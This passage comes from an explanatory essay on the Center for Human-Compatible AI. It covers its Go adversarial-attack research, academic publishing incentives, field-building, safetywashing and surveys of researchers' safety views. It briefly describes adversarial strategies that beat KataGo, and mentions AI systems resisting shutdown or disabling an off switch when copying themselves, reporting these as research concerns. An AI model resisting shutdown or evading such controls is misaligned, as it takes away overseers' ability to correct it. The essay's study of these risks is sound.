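| Wu's training positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
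| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone gift, the defender needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rules then forbid it from capturing one back. Nobody had seen this attack on KataGo before. The defense had failed to fix the old weakness and didn't protect against this new one either.

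The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 visits, and the nine-round defender almost always beat the attackers it had already faced. However, it didn't learn to recognize the trap in general. The rings all look like the same trap to a human, and an experienced player can easily tell a novice how to avoid it, but a program trained on many examples still lost to a ring with a slightly different shape inside it.

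These results give machine learning researchers a concrete reason to doubt that better average performance will make a system reliable, whatever they think about future superintelligence. Go may be an unusual case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but its clear rules and limited set of moves ought to make it easier to defend than most things people want AI to do.

The added effect of publishing at ICML is less clear. Wu had already changed KataGo's training about seven months before the conference, after seeing a preprint, and the authors gave him game records to use. Four of the 2024 paper's five authors had also worked on the original attack, so it is weak evidence of wider influence. However, Tseng and colleagues mention another group that tested a new kind of network on ring positions from the original work.

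Around the same time, Finbarr Timbers and others got a competing result. They trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Even without CHAI, researchers would probably have learned that strong Go programs had serious weaknesses, but they might have taken longer to learn that the weaknesses persisted at ten million visits or that a person could exploit them.

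### What the venues reward

The most visible drawback of publishing at a conference is delay. The preprint of *Adversarial Policies* came out in May 2019, almost a year before the conference that published it, and the gap for the Go attack paper was about eight months. Preprints spare readers most of that wait, but a student who needs an acceptance before applying for jobs still has to wait. Revising a rejected paper also takes time that could have gone into the next project.

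Reviewers also look for novelty, and some prefer a complicated method to a simple one that works equally well. A better score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods, makes a paper easier to defend. But authors can get a better score without making much progress, for example by reporting results only on the easier of two datasets, or by improving on one measure while getting worse on another that the reviewers don't ask about. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Gavin Leech and his coauthors describe 43 practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine reported results. They blame the strong incentive, for companies as well as academics, to report the best result yet on some measure.

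A more serious problem for alignment is that researchers choose questions partly because they can publish the answers. Counting the games that KataGo loses is easy, but there is no equally simple score for whether a machine has understood what a person wants. A student with a deadline has good reason to pick the question that is easier to score, so the harder one can be neglected even if nobody forbids it.

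Authors may also leave out the reason they care about a problem. Dan Hendrycks, the CHAI graduate who now runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three other researchers for an academic audience. Hendrycks later explained that fully addressing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, would have put off many of these readers. He and a coauthor therefore wrote a forum post that discussed many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. The academic paper may have reached people who would have stopped reading the forum post. But readers who don't know why a problem was posed can easily solve a version of it that doesn't serve the original purpose.

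Some publishable work also makes AI more capable. For example, a robot that copes with unexpected situations is both safer and a better product. A single academic paper probably has a small effect on capabilities compared with companies' own work. For a center with about 20 PhD students, the student time spent on such a paper may be a bigger drawback than its effect on capabilities.

### How much of CHAI's work is about alignment?

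Critics of the academic route worry that these incentives will draw a center away from alignment, as its students find ordinary machine learning easier to publish and end up working mostly on that.

Russell's report for May 2022 to May 2023 allows a rough test. It lists 37 different papers, 22 by Russell and the graduate students and 15 by research fellows and affiliates. The report gives titles but no abstracts, so the sorting below is based on titles alone. The "alignment" category includes papers on learning what people want, working with them and not manipulating them.

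| Subject | Russell and graduate students | Fellows and affiliates | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Social impact | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| General machine learning and other | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 37 |

The last column makes the center look less focused than it is, because affiliates have their own research programs. Their papers include one on legal markets and several on how people play cooperation games. The 22 papers by Russell and the students are a fairer sample, but even among these, slightly more are about general machine learning than about alignment.

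Several of these papers could go in another row, so the number on alignment could be anywhere from five to eleven of the 22. A broad definition of alignment might add three of the nine general papers, one on software for learning from demonstrations and two on how agents coordinate. A narrow one might leave out three of the eight alignment papers, which are on honest predictions, human-AI collaboration and recommender systems that change users' preferences. Even under the broad definition, six papers have no obvious connection to alignment, including two on offline reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from a fixed record of past behavior instead of by trial and error.

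Some of the alignment papers were also less prominent than they appear on the list. *The Expertise Problem*, about learning from people who know different things, is listed as a NeurIPS paper, but it won its award at a safety workshop held alongside the main conference. Another paper on learning from several teachers appeared at a similar workshop. Workshops usually accept papers more readily than main conferences do, and hiring committees give workshop papers less weight.

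The objection is partly right, although a single year can't show whether the share of general work was growing. CHAI also never promised to work only on alignment, and its publications page lists "various AI capabilities" among its other areas of interest. A doctoral student may also need a few conventional papers to learn the trade and to convince a hiring committee.

Critch and David Krueger made a stronger case for varied research in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES. They explained how each of 29 areas of AI research was relevant to existential risk. They also argued that an AI system could become impossible to stop without being superintelligent, and called such a system "prepotent". If they are right, research on ordinary-looking systems could matter more than it would if only machines that surpassed humans at everything were dangerous.

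Their analysis also drew attention to a little-studied danger, in which several independent AI systems interact in ways nobody has analyzed. Russell said in 2020 that this would be a significant part of CHAI's future research. The two papers on coordination therefore fit a plan the center had already announced, which is a much better justification than one found afterwards. The papers on offline reinforcement learning are harder to defend this way. With 29 areas to choose from, someone could connect almost any AI project to existential risk, so a connection alone doesn't show that the project was a good use of a student's time.

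### Does ordinary academic research help?

Drift would do less harm if ordinary academic research were already helping with alignment. Leech argued in a 2020 forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, that it was. He declared a conflict of interest, as he was a PhD student at the time. He compared ordinary academic AI research with the dedicated safety work associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He did not treat CHAI as a typical university group and left it out of his academic total.

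His estimate started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated the share of their work that was relevant to long-term safety:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that advances capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then assumed that this academic work was 80% less effective per unit than dedicated work.

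Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 90%, S 2%, CS 5% and SL 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, which for 90,000 academics is equivalent to 585 people, or 117 after the 80% discount. For comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom he knew 37 to be working full-time. But SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so lowering it from 10% to 1% reduces the 117 people to about 12. The large number of academics therefore matters only if work on today's systems carries over to much more powerful ones, which his critics doubt.

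One commenter, whom others call Buck, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought alignment probably needed "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems. He estimated that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, then two by dedicated researchers from a single year that Leech considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across.

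Other commenters questioned the discount. One could imagine that not knowing about existential risk made research on a relevant topic only 10% less useful, but would not have been surprised if it made the research 98% less useful. Another was pessimistic about formal methods because they prove that a program meets a precise specification, and nobody yet has one for "doesn't manipulate us". Dedicated researchers would have to work out that specification first.

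Leech later judged that his argument was sound but his numbers were wrong. That is reasonable, since one guess can change his model's answer tenfold. His verdict leaves open which kinds of academic work carry over, and the two cases from CHAI suggest different answers. The theorem about cooperating programs came from people deliberately working on advanced AI, and it is hard to see who else would have needed it. In the Go case, other researchers trying to measure how easily game-playing programs could be exploited found a similar weakness at about the same time.

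Companies also have reasons to work on robustness. A commenter who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics described unfamiliar data as a huge problem that every major company using machine learning had strong incentives to solve. If so, a center may add more by having a student work on learning human preferences or preventing manipulation, even when a robustness paper would be easier to publish.

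## How centers try to change what counts as legitimate research

A PhD student who picks an unusual question takes a career risk, and the size of that risk depends largely on what other people think of the question. Suppose a student submits four papers and needs two acceptances to compete for a good job. If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, the student has about a 26% chance of getting at least two accepted. If reviewers find the subject odd and accept such papers half as often, that chance falls to about 8%. Students can resubmit rejected papers, which reduces the effect, but the difference might still lead a sensible student to choose another subject.

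Legitimacy removes this penalty and tends to build on itself. Hiring committees look at what reviewers have accepted, funders ask established professors for advice, and conference organizers recruit reviewers who have published before. Once a few papers on a subject are accepted, their authors begin to review later ones. When a subject has no published authors, few reviewers understand it well enough to defend it.

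David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES with Critch and is now a professor in Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

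### Four goals and a policy of openness

In 2020 Russell listed four goals for CHAI's influence on other researchers:

- **Values-based community building.** CHAI wanted to connect people, inside and outside AI, who were beginning to share its moral concerns about large-scale risks. They could then support one another, and some would gain a sense of belonging.
- **Intellectual recruitment.** It wanted to get researchers in many disciplines seriously interested in beneficial AI and keep them interested.
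- **Legitimacy building.** It would be open about wanting to reduce risk, so that others would find it easier to join in, publish papers and write funding proposals.
- **Engagement with other societal-scale risks.** It considered these risks important in themselves, and hoped that work on them would bring in new ideas and strengthen a shared commitment to humanity.

The first two goals could attract different people. A mathematician might enjoy assistance games without worrying about human extinction, and would publish research on them for as long as the problems stayed interesting. Someone with a moral reason to work on these problems is more likely to stay when another subject becomes fashionable.

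Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons is an example of the fourth goal. He made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) and gave two reasons for connecting such weapons with existential risk. If governments can't restrict machines that decide to kill people, they may find it harder to restrict other kinds of AI. And if people lose control of an AI system, a large stock of computer-controlled weapons would make the situation worse.

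The argument for openness depends on who takes the risk. A junior researcher who mentions human extinction in a grant proposal may look eccentric. If a famous professor has already said the same thing in a conference paper, the junior researcher can cite him. Russell risked little by going first, because he had a secure job and a well-known textbook. He had to do it publicly, since students can't learn what reviewers will tolerate from what professors agree on in private.

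Hendrycks instead left most of the discussion of existential risk out of his academic paper on unsolved safety problems. That did little to make the motive respectable, so the next author who wanted to state it faced the same risk. But stating the motive openly can also backfire, because readers who share the suspicion Saphra described may stop listening when a technical paper makes a moral appeal. Openness probably works best for authors whose technical reputation is already secure.

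### Safety as part of the definition

Russell argues that safety is part of the definition of good AI, just as civil engineers treat keeping a bridge standing under ordinary traffic as part of building it, not as a separate specialty. On this view, a system that harms people by pursuing the wrong objective is badly made, even if it pursues that objective cleverly. If researchers accept this, those who ignore safety will have to justify that choice, instead of safety researchers having to explain why their work counts as AI.

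Russell's popular book *Human Compatible* (2019) had a similar purpose. One of its two main goals was to place safety research "squarely at the center of AI's intellectual tradition". Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, wrote that the book had converted him to Russell's concerns, and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Book endorsements are chosen for being favorable, but Pearl's suggests that it mattered that the argument came from someone inside the field.

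The comparison with bridges is limited because engineers can calculate the load a bridge will carry, while nobody can calculate whether a very capable AI system will do what people want. Finding a way to do so is a large part of the research problem. A bridge collapse is also obvious to everyone, and engineers work under building codes, licensing rules and the threat of lawsuits. The analogy is a good reason to treat safety as part of an AI researcher's job, but redefining the job would not provide the methods or the enforcement.

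If safety is part of making AI well, it is a very broad subject, since a hiring program that discriminates against women is badly made too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a similarly broad definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that researchers and organizations in the field often think and talk in ways that don't fit this definition. A broad definition brings in more allies, but it also makes it easier for researchers to call their work AI safety.

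### The textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, is CHAI's most direct way to reach students at other universities. The fourth edition, from 2020, describes the dangers of the standard model and the principles of CHAI's alternative, and includes most of the technical material from the center's main papers. According to Russell, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used the book in 2020. He also cited a 2016 survey in *Nature* that ranked it as the most widely adopted of about 80,000 computer science textbooks.

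Those figures mostly reflect the reach of earlier editions, since Russell gave them in the year the fourth edition appeared. Lecturers can also skip the new material, because no course covers all 1,133 pages. Judging the effect on students would require knowing how many courses assign the pages on risk.

The earlier editions may have helped create the problem. In his interview with ERR Novaator, Russell said that the first edition, which he dated to 1994, had organized all of AI around the idea of an intelligent agent. He had overlooked the assumption he now calls the standard model, in which the agent maximizes some measure of performance. A route planner, for example, is scored on finding the shortest path, a game program on winning, and a robot on picking up a cup. This works in a textbook, but in the real world, he said, people can't fit everything that matters into a single measure.

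He also couldn't remember any computer science textbook with a chapter on ethics, or any lecturer who mentioned the subject while he was a doctoral student. He attributed this partly to the youth of the discipline and partly to a belief that something on a screen couldn't kill anyone or send them to prison. If one book helped a generation of researchers take a fixed objective for granted, a corrected edition could plausibly help the next generation question it. This would be slow, since someone who read the 2020 edition as an undergraduate in 2021 could still be a PhD student in 2026.

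When asked about a fifth edition, Russell first listed technical additions: larger language models trained on far more data, teaching models to reason before they answer, and post-training, in which developers teach a raw language model to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. He thought these would require only a modest update, because researchers understand them in outline but have little detailed theory. He would also keep the older material. He regards the current focus on language models as a fashion, like the 1980s boom in expert systems. Researchers who kept working on neural networks during that boom made today's models possible.

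The new material could matter more for alignment's legitimacy than for its theory. Russell described the broader aim of post-training as getting the system to act in people's interests. A textbook that covered post-training would present a form of alignment as a normal step in building an AI system, which is the goal of the bridge argument. But AI companies, rather than CHAI, made that step routine.

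### Workshops, jobs and a professional association

CHAI builds a community mainly through its annual workshop. Attendance grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online. Past participants recommend most of the guests, and a few newcomers join each year. In 2020 Russell reported that a little over half the participants had significantly changed their work as a result.

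If everyone had answered, that would be roughly 75 to 80 people, a large effect for one event. But the participants judged their own changes, and Russell didn't say how many answered or what they changed. Someone who started reading new papers and someone who abandoned a research program could both have said yes. The invitation system also favors people who already know someone in the community, so the workshop probably does more to keep sympathetic researchers involved than to persuade skeptics.

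Faculty hiring changes the norms more permanently. A new professor can admit students, design courses and vote on later hires, often for decades. Hadfield-Menell's appointment at MIT therefore tested whether a department would accept misalignment as the subject of a job talk. CHAI also kept in touch with professors elsewhere, hoping they would start their own centers. In 2020 it listed contacts at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and a group in Toronto preparing a proposal for an institute costing $12 million to $24 million. These were contacts and plans, so CHAI deserves only limited credit for whatever came of them.

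The field also lacked a professional organization. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, a 2021 paper, described AI safety as a nascent research community without its own conference, though it had regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI. Russell is now president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (NDTV India, 2026), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Such an association can choose reviewers who already accept safety questions as legitimate research, and it can speak for researchers in many countries, which one Berkeley center can't.

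The association's name joins two groups that have often worked separately. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, while many in AI safety worry about much more capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes subfields that often share terminology but differ in motivation and scope. An association for both puts CHAI's fourth goal into practice on a larger scale. It also conflicts somewhat with the bridge argument, because a separate conference could let other AI researchers treat safety as someone else's specialty. That risk depends largely on whether the association's members also keep publishing in mainstream venues.

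### Making a law look reasonable before it exists

In February 2026, Russell said that policymakers would probably take concrete action on AI safety only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Research done before then could still affect which rules they would consider practical.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a long forum post from November 2020, Critch argued that published research can make it harder for AI developers to resist what he called "governance demand". He meant social or political pressure on developers to bring about or avoid some large-scale effect, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. A company can resist by claiming that nobody knows how to meet the demand. That claim is easy to maintain when a solution is ten years of research away, but harder to defend once computer scientists have published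 one. Lawmakers can then require the solution without seeming unreasonable.

Critch therefore thought researchers should try to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions early. He considered this the most important kind of work a computer scientist could do for humanity's survival. He thought fairness research was already helping in this way, because it responded to a public demand and helped to legitimize AI governance in general. He also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, since that would make later claims of feasibility less believable.

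The post scored ten research areas, seven of which are listed below. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and the neglect scores for 2030 were predictions.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
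| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Robustness in new conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |

Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, and computational social choice studies ways to combine many people's preferences. Both could help a public authority govern AI. Critch's low scores are surprising from someone at CHAI, because learning people's preferences is central to assistance games. He worried that work on one system serving one person would be inadequate in a world of many systems and many people. He also expected companies to work on robustness anyway, because they need it to sell products. His argument therefore supports legitimizing research in advance, but not CHAI's choice of which research to legitimize.

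Russell told ERR Novaator that a universal off switch for AI agents was technically difficult but essential. It would need a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model couldn't break, disable or delete when it copied itself. At present, a company could plausibly object that no such switch exists. A convincing university prototype would weaken that objection, though the company could still claim that it wouldn't work on a much larger system.

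Critch said only that research often has to come before a law, and there are exceptions. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut some emissions by about 90% before they had the technology to do it. A determined enough government can set the requirement first and leave the industry to find a solution. Early research probably matters most when political support is weaker and opponents could defeat a bill by claiming that its requirements are impossible to meet.

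### What a theory of intellectual movements adds

Sociologists have studied how groups of scholars change their disciplines. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) offers four propositions about when such groups emerge and succeed. It defines a movement as an organized, temporary effort to promote ideas or methods that the field finds contentious. In a 2014 interview published by MIRI, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said it was largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. He argued that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances to overturn an orthodoxy. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, was then MIRI's director and later joined Open Philanthropy, so people close to alignment funding were studying how movements succeed before CHAI existed.

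According to the first proposition, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to the main tendencies of their field. CHAI fits this closely, since Russell objects to a framework he taught to much of the discipline.

The second condition is resources, and CHAI meets it only in part. It has had generous gifts and Berkeley's prestige, but under the theory, resources also include jobs and access to rare equipment or data. Academic jobs are scarce, and companies control the most capable models and most of the computing power needed to study them.

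The third proposition is that movements do better when members have places to spend time with potential recruits. CHAI had courses, internships and a floor it shared with the Berkeley AI Research Lab. These were valuable at Berkeley but did little for a student in Texas or Toronto, which is one reason alumni who become professors elsewhere matter so much.

Finally, success depends on framing the movement's ideas around what people in the field already care about. The bridge argument does this by appealing to professional pride. Russell's technical framing may be even more useful. He describes the new model as strictly more general than the standard one, because a machine certain of its objective is a special case of one that may be uncertain. This is easier for researchers to accept than being told their work was a mistake, because they can keep their old results as answers to the special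 case.

The theory explains how movements gain prestige and stable institutions, but not how they influence companies that don't depend on academic approval, which CHAI also has to do.

Effective altruism, an outside movement, supplied much of the money and some of the recruits. Frickel mentioned that the sociologist Mikaila Arthur wanted to extend the theory to outside social movements that press for change within universities. Her version seems to fit CHAI's situation better.

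The theory also can't predict whether CHAI will succeed. Frickel and Gross presented their propositions as a starting point based on case studies, and Frickel acknowledged that such studies don't produce general conclusions. Many failed movements may also have had a famous founder and a rich donor.

### Did donors and a close community set the agenda?

Critics object that the same people decide which risks matter, pay for the research and judge the results. Shazeda Ahmed and others made this case in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize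 competitions.

To show how these reinforce one another, they imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student still goes to the same forums for research on making the models safer. Large donations helped the community grow, notably in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt later that year.

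Close communities can do good research, but outsiders learn less from their members' agreement. When ten researchers consider a problem urgent after reading different evidence, their agreement is informative. It may be little more informative than one researcher's opinion if all ten learned about the problem from the same forum and depend on the same donor.

CHAI has ties to this community. Most of its known gifts came from Open Philanthropy. According to Russell, some of its students and staff acted as "ambassadors" at effective altruism conferences for people interested in AI safety. Adam Gleave volunteered for the movement's career service, 80,000 Hours. Russell sat on the advisory boards of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and the latter also gave him money.

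However, some of the criticism applies less to CHAI than to its allies. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticizes the field for neglecting anti-Black racism, calls AI safety an insular community that developed mainly outside the academy. CHAI sent most of its papers to mainstream conferences, where strangers could reject them. Their review is a check on whether the work is sound, but a weaker check on whether the question was the best one to ask, because reviewers see only the papers that someone chose to write.

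Donors have also shaped academic disciplines before. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) placed effective altruism in a longer history of philanthropists who shaped new fields of expertise. Drawing partly on interviews with people in effective altruism and existential risk research, they found varied and disputed ambitions to direct research and change who belongs to expert communities. If funders and their advisers disagree among themselves, they are less likely to be imposing a single plan.

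*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal, acknowledges the danger of everyone thinking alike. To counter it, the proposal recommends formal rules requiring researchers to document their work, share its materials publicly and let others verify it. These rules would help outsiders find errors in finished studies but would do less about studies that were never funded.

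*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum analysis, gives a different reason to doubt that donors control the agenda. It found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and that funding and research attention rarely coincided. Interpretability, for example, received about 37 times the scientific attention expected from its roughly $1 million in grants.

Neither finding is conclusive. Companies pay for a lot of interpretability research from their own budgets, which wouldn't show up as grants. Transformer reported that Hendrycks has blamed the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability on the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Government money may not bring in a new outlook either, because members of the community also work in policy organizations.

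Mainstream computer science also has powerful patrons. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's introduction to a journal issue on AI and power. Burrell and Metcalf argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seemed to limit what people could say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, CHAI can't escape outside influence just by moving from a donor-funded community to a conference full of company researchers. Having several funders with different interests may give it more independence.

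### When the label spreads without the substance

Success in making safety research admired also gives people a reason to apply the name to work they would have done anyway. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about this in a 2024 paper on why academics were taking up the popular kind of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from a model's general ability. It defined safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, a CHAI graduate, co-wrote the paper, which warned about how others used the "safety" label.

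The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. Then they ranked the same models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they treated anything under 40% as low. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used to train each model.

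| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capability | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench and training computation | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena and capability | 62.1% |
| Chatbot Arena and training computation | 61.5% |
| Capability tests with one another, on average | 67.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how well a model's answers match what people prefer. Ren and colleagues counted both as alignment benchmarks, but models' scores on them largely reflected general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better alignment score and advertise the model as safer without having done any safety research.

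The result doesn't show that learning human preferences is useless for safety. People usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so a more capable chatbot will tend to win their votes. Those votes don't measure whether a machine defers to people when it is unsure what they want, which is the property CHAI cares about. A correlation across different models also can't show whether a particular method would make one model safer at the same level of ability. The researchers pointed out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good either, since a test could be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing important.

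They recommended that the creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly the scores correlate with capability. Reviewers could then judge a benchmark by more than the word "safety" in its title. The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

By late 2025 the publication Transformer was using "safety-washing" to describe more than misleading benchmarks. It also applied the term to company leaders who warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then present their own safety research as a reason to let them build it first. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Transformer is not a neutral observer of the field because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, although much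 of the article criticizes the community that Coefficient Giving supports.

When professors treat alignment as serious science, a company can get better publicity from announcing that it does alignment research. But the same professors are better placed to object when the research is poor, if the company publishes enough for them to check it.

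## Whether research norms have changed and what caused it

Crediting CHAI with changing research norms requires evidence that the norms changed and that the center helped change them. There is fairly good evidence that they changed, but the evidence about why is much weaker, and the timing doesn't favor any single explanation.

### What machine learning researchers say they want

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. It has surveyed authors from leading machine learning venues four times, each time asking how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The five possible answers ranged from "much less" to "much more". AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, rather than at making AI more capable.

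The first survey ran in spring 2016, a few months before CHAI opened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that 35% of respondents answered "more" and 12% "much more", while 41% wanted no change. By 2022, the combined share answering "more" or "much more" had reached 69%. The newest survey ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the combined share as 72%.

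The 2019 row below comes from a separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which asked a similar question.

| When the survey ran | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted higher priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| Fall 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

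The 22-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be luck. Chance would very rarely produce it, even if only 100 people had answered the question each time. The small increases since then could easily be noise.

The low response rates are a bigger worry, because people who already care about safety may be more willing to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists precautions such as leaving risk out of the invitation and paying respondents, and it reports that about 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, about 67% of the other respondents would have wanted it too. A milder bias could remain, but committed safety researchers can't account for most of the result.

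Respondents could also easily support more safety research because the question defined it broadly and didn't make them choose what to cut. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals, so someone could ask for much more safety research while thinking mainly of deepfakes. Respondents also split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The surveys therefore show that safety in a broad sense has become popular, but CHAI wanted more than that.

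One survey question was closer to CHAI's own concern. In 2016 it included an excerpt from an argument by Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 39% of respondents thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. In 2023, 54% said the same of the alignment problem. However, 63% of the 2016 respondents also thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and a student choosing a thesis topic would have had good reason to give that answer more weight than the one about importance.

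### How much they know about it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew several ideas from safety research and, for comparison, ideas from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

| Idea | Academics who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
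|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 30% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimization: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 26% |
| Markov random fields: a way to represent how variables depend on their neighbors | 44% |

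Academics were more familiar with the alignment problem than with Markov random fields, which have been in textbooks for decades. That would have been surprising in 2016. But most knew little about more specific ideas, including instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for expecting a capable machine to resist being switched off. Of all respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract of Field's paper incorrectly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

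The sample probably makes safety ideas look better known than they are. Most of the safety researchers in it came from the fellowship program that supported the study, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Many researchers seem to accept the subject as legitimate without accepting its advocates' arguments.

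People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to consider the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation may also arise because worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

In a small experiment more directly relevant to CHAI, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including an excerpt by Russell, and asked about their opinions before and after reading. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result still suggests that one good essay by a famous professor won't change many researchers' minds, though working near him for years might have more effect.

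Researchers also don't seem to think about extreme risks often. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. Only about 4% of those invited took part, so AI Impacts considers that study less reliable than its own. The two results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

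### What they publish and who pays

Researchers' behavior is better evidence of a norm than their survey answers. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found that safety research had increased significantly since 2015, so the growth began shortly before CHAI did.

AI safety is still a small research field. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The number published each year more than quadrupled over that period, though AI research as a whole also grew quickly. The count ends just as ChatGPT was released, so the current share may well be higher. Even so, many more researchers want safety research to be done than work on it themselves.

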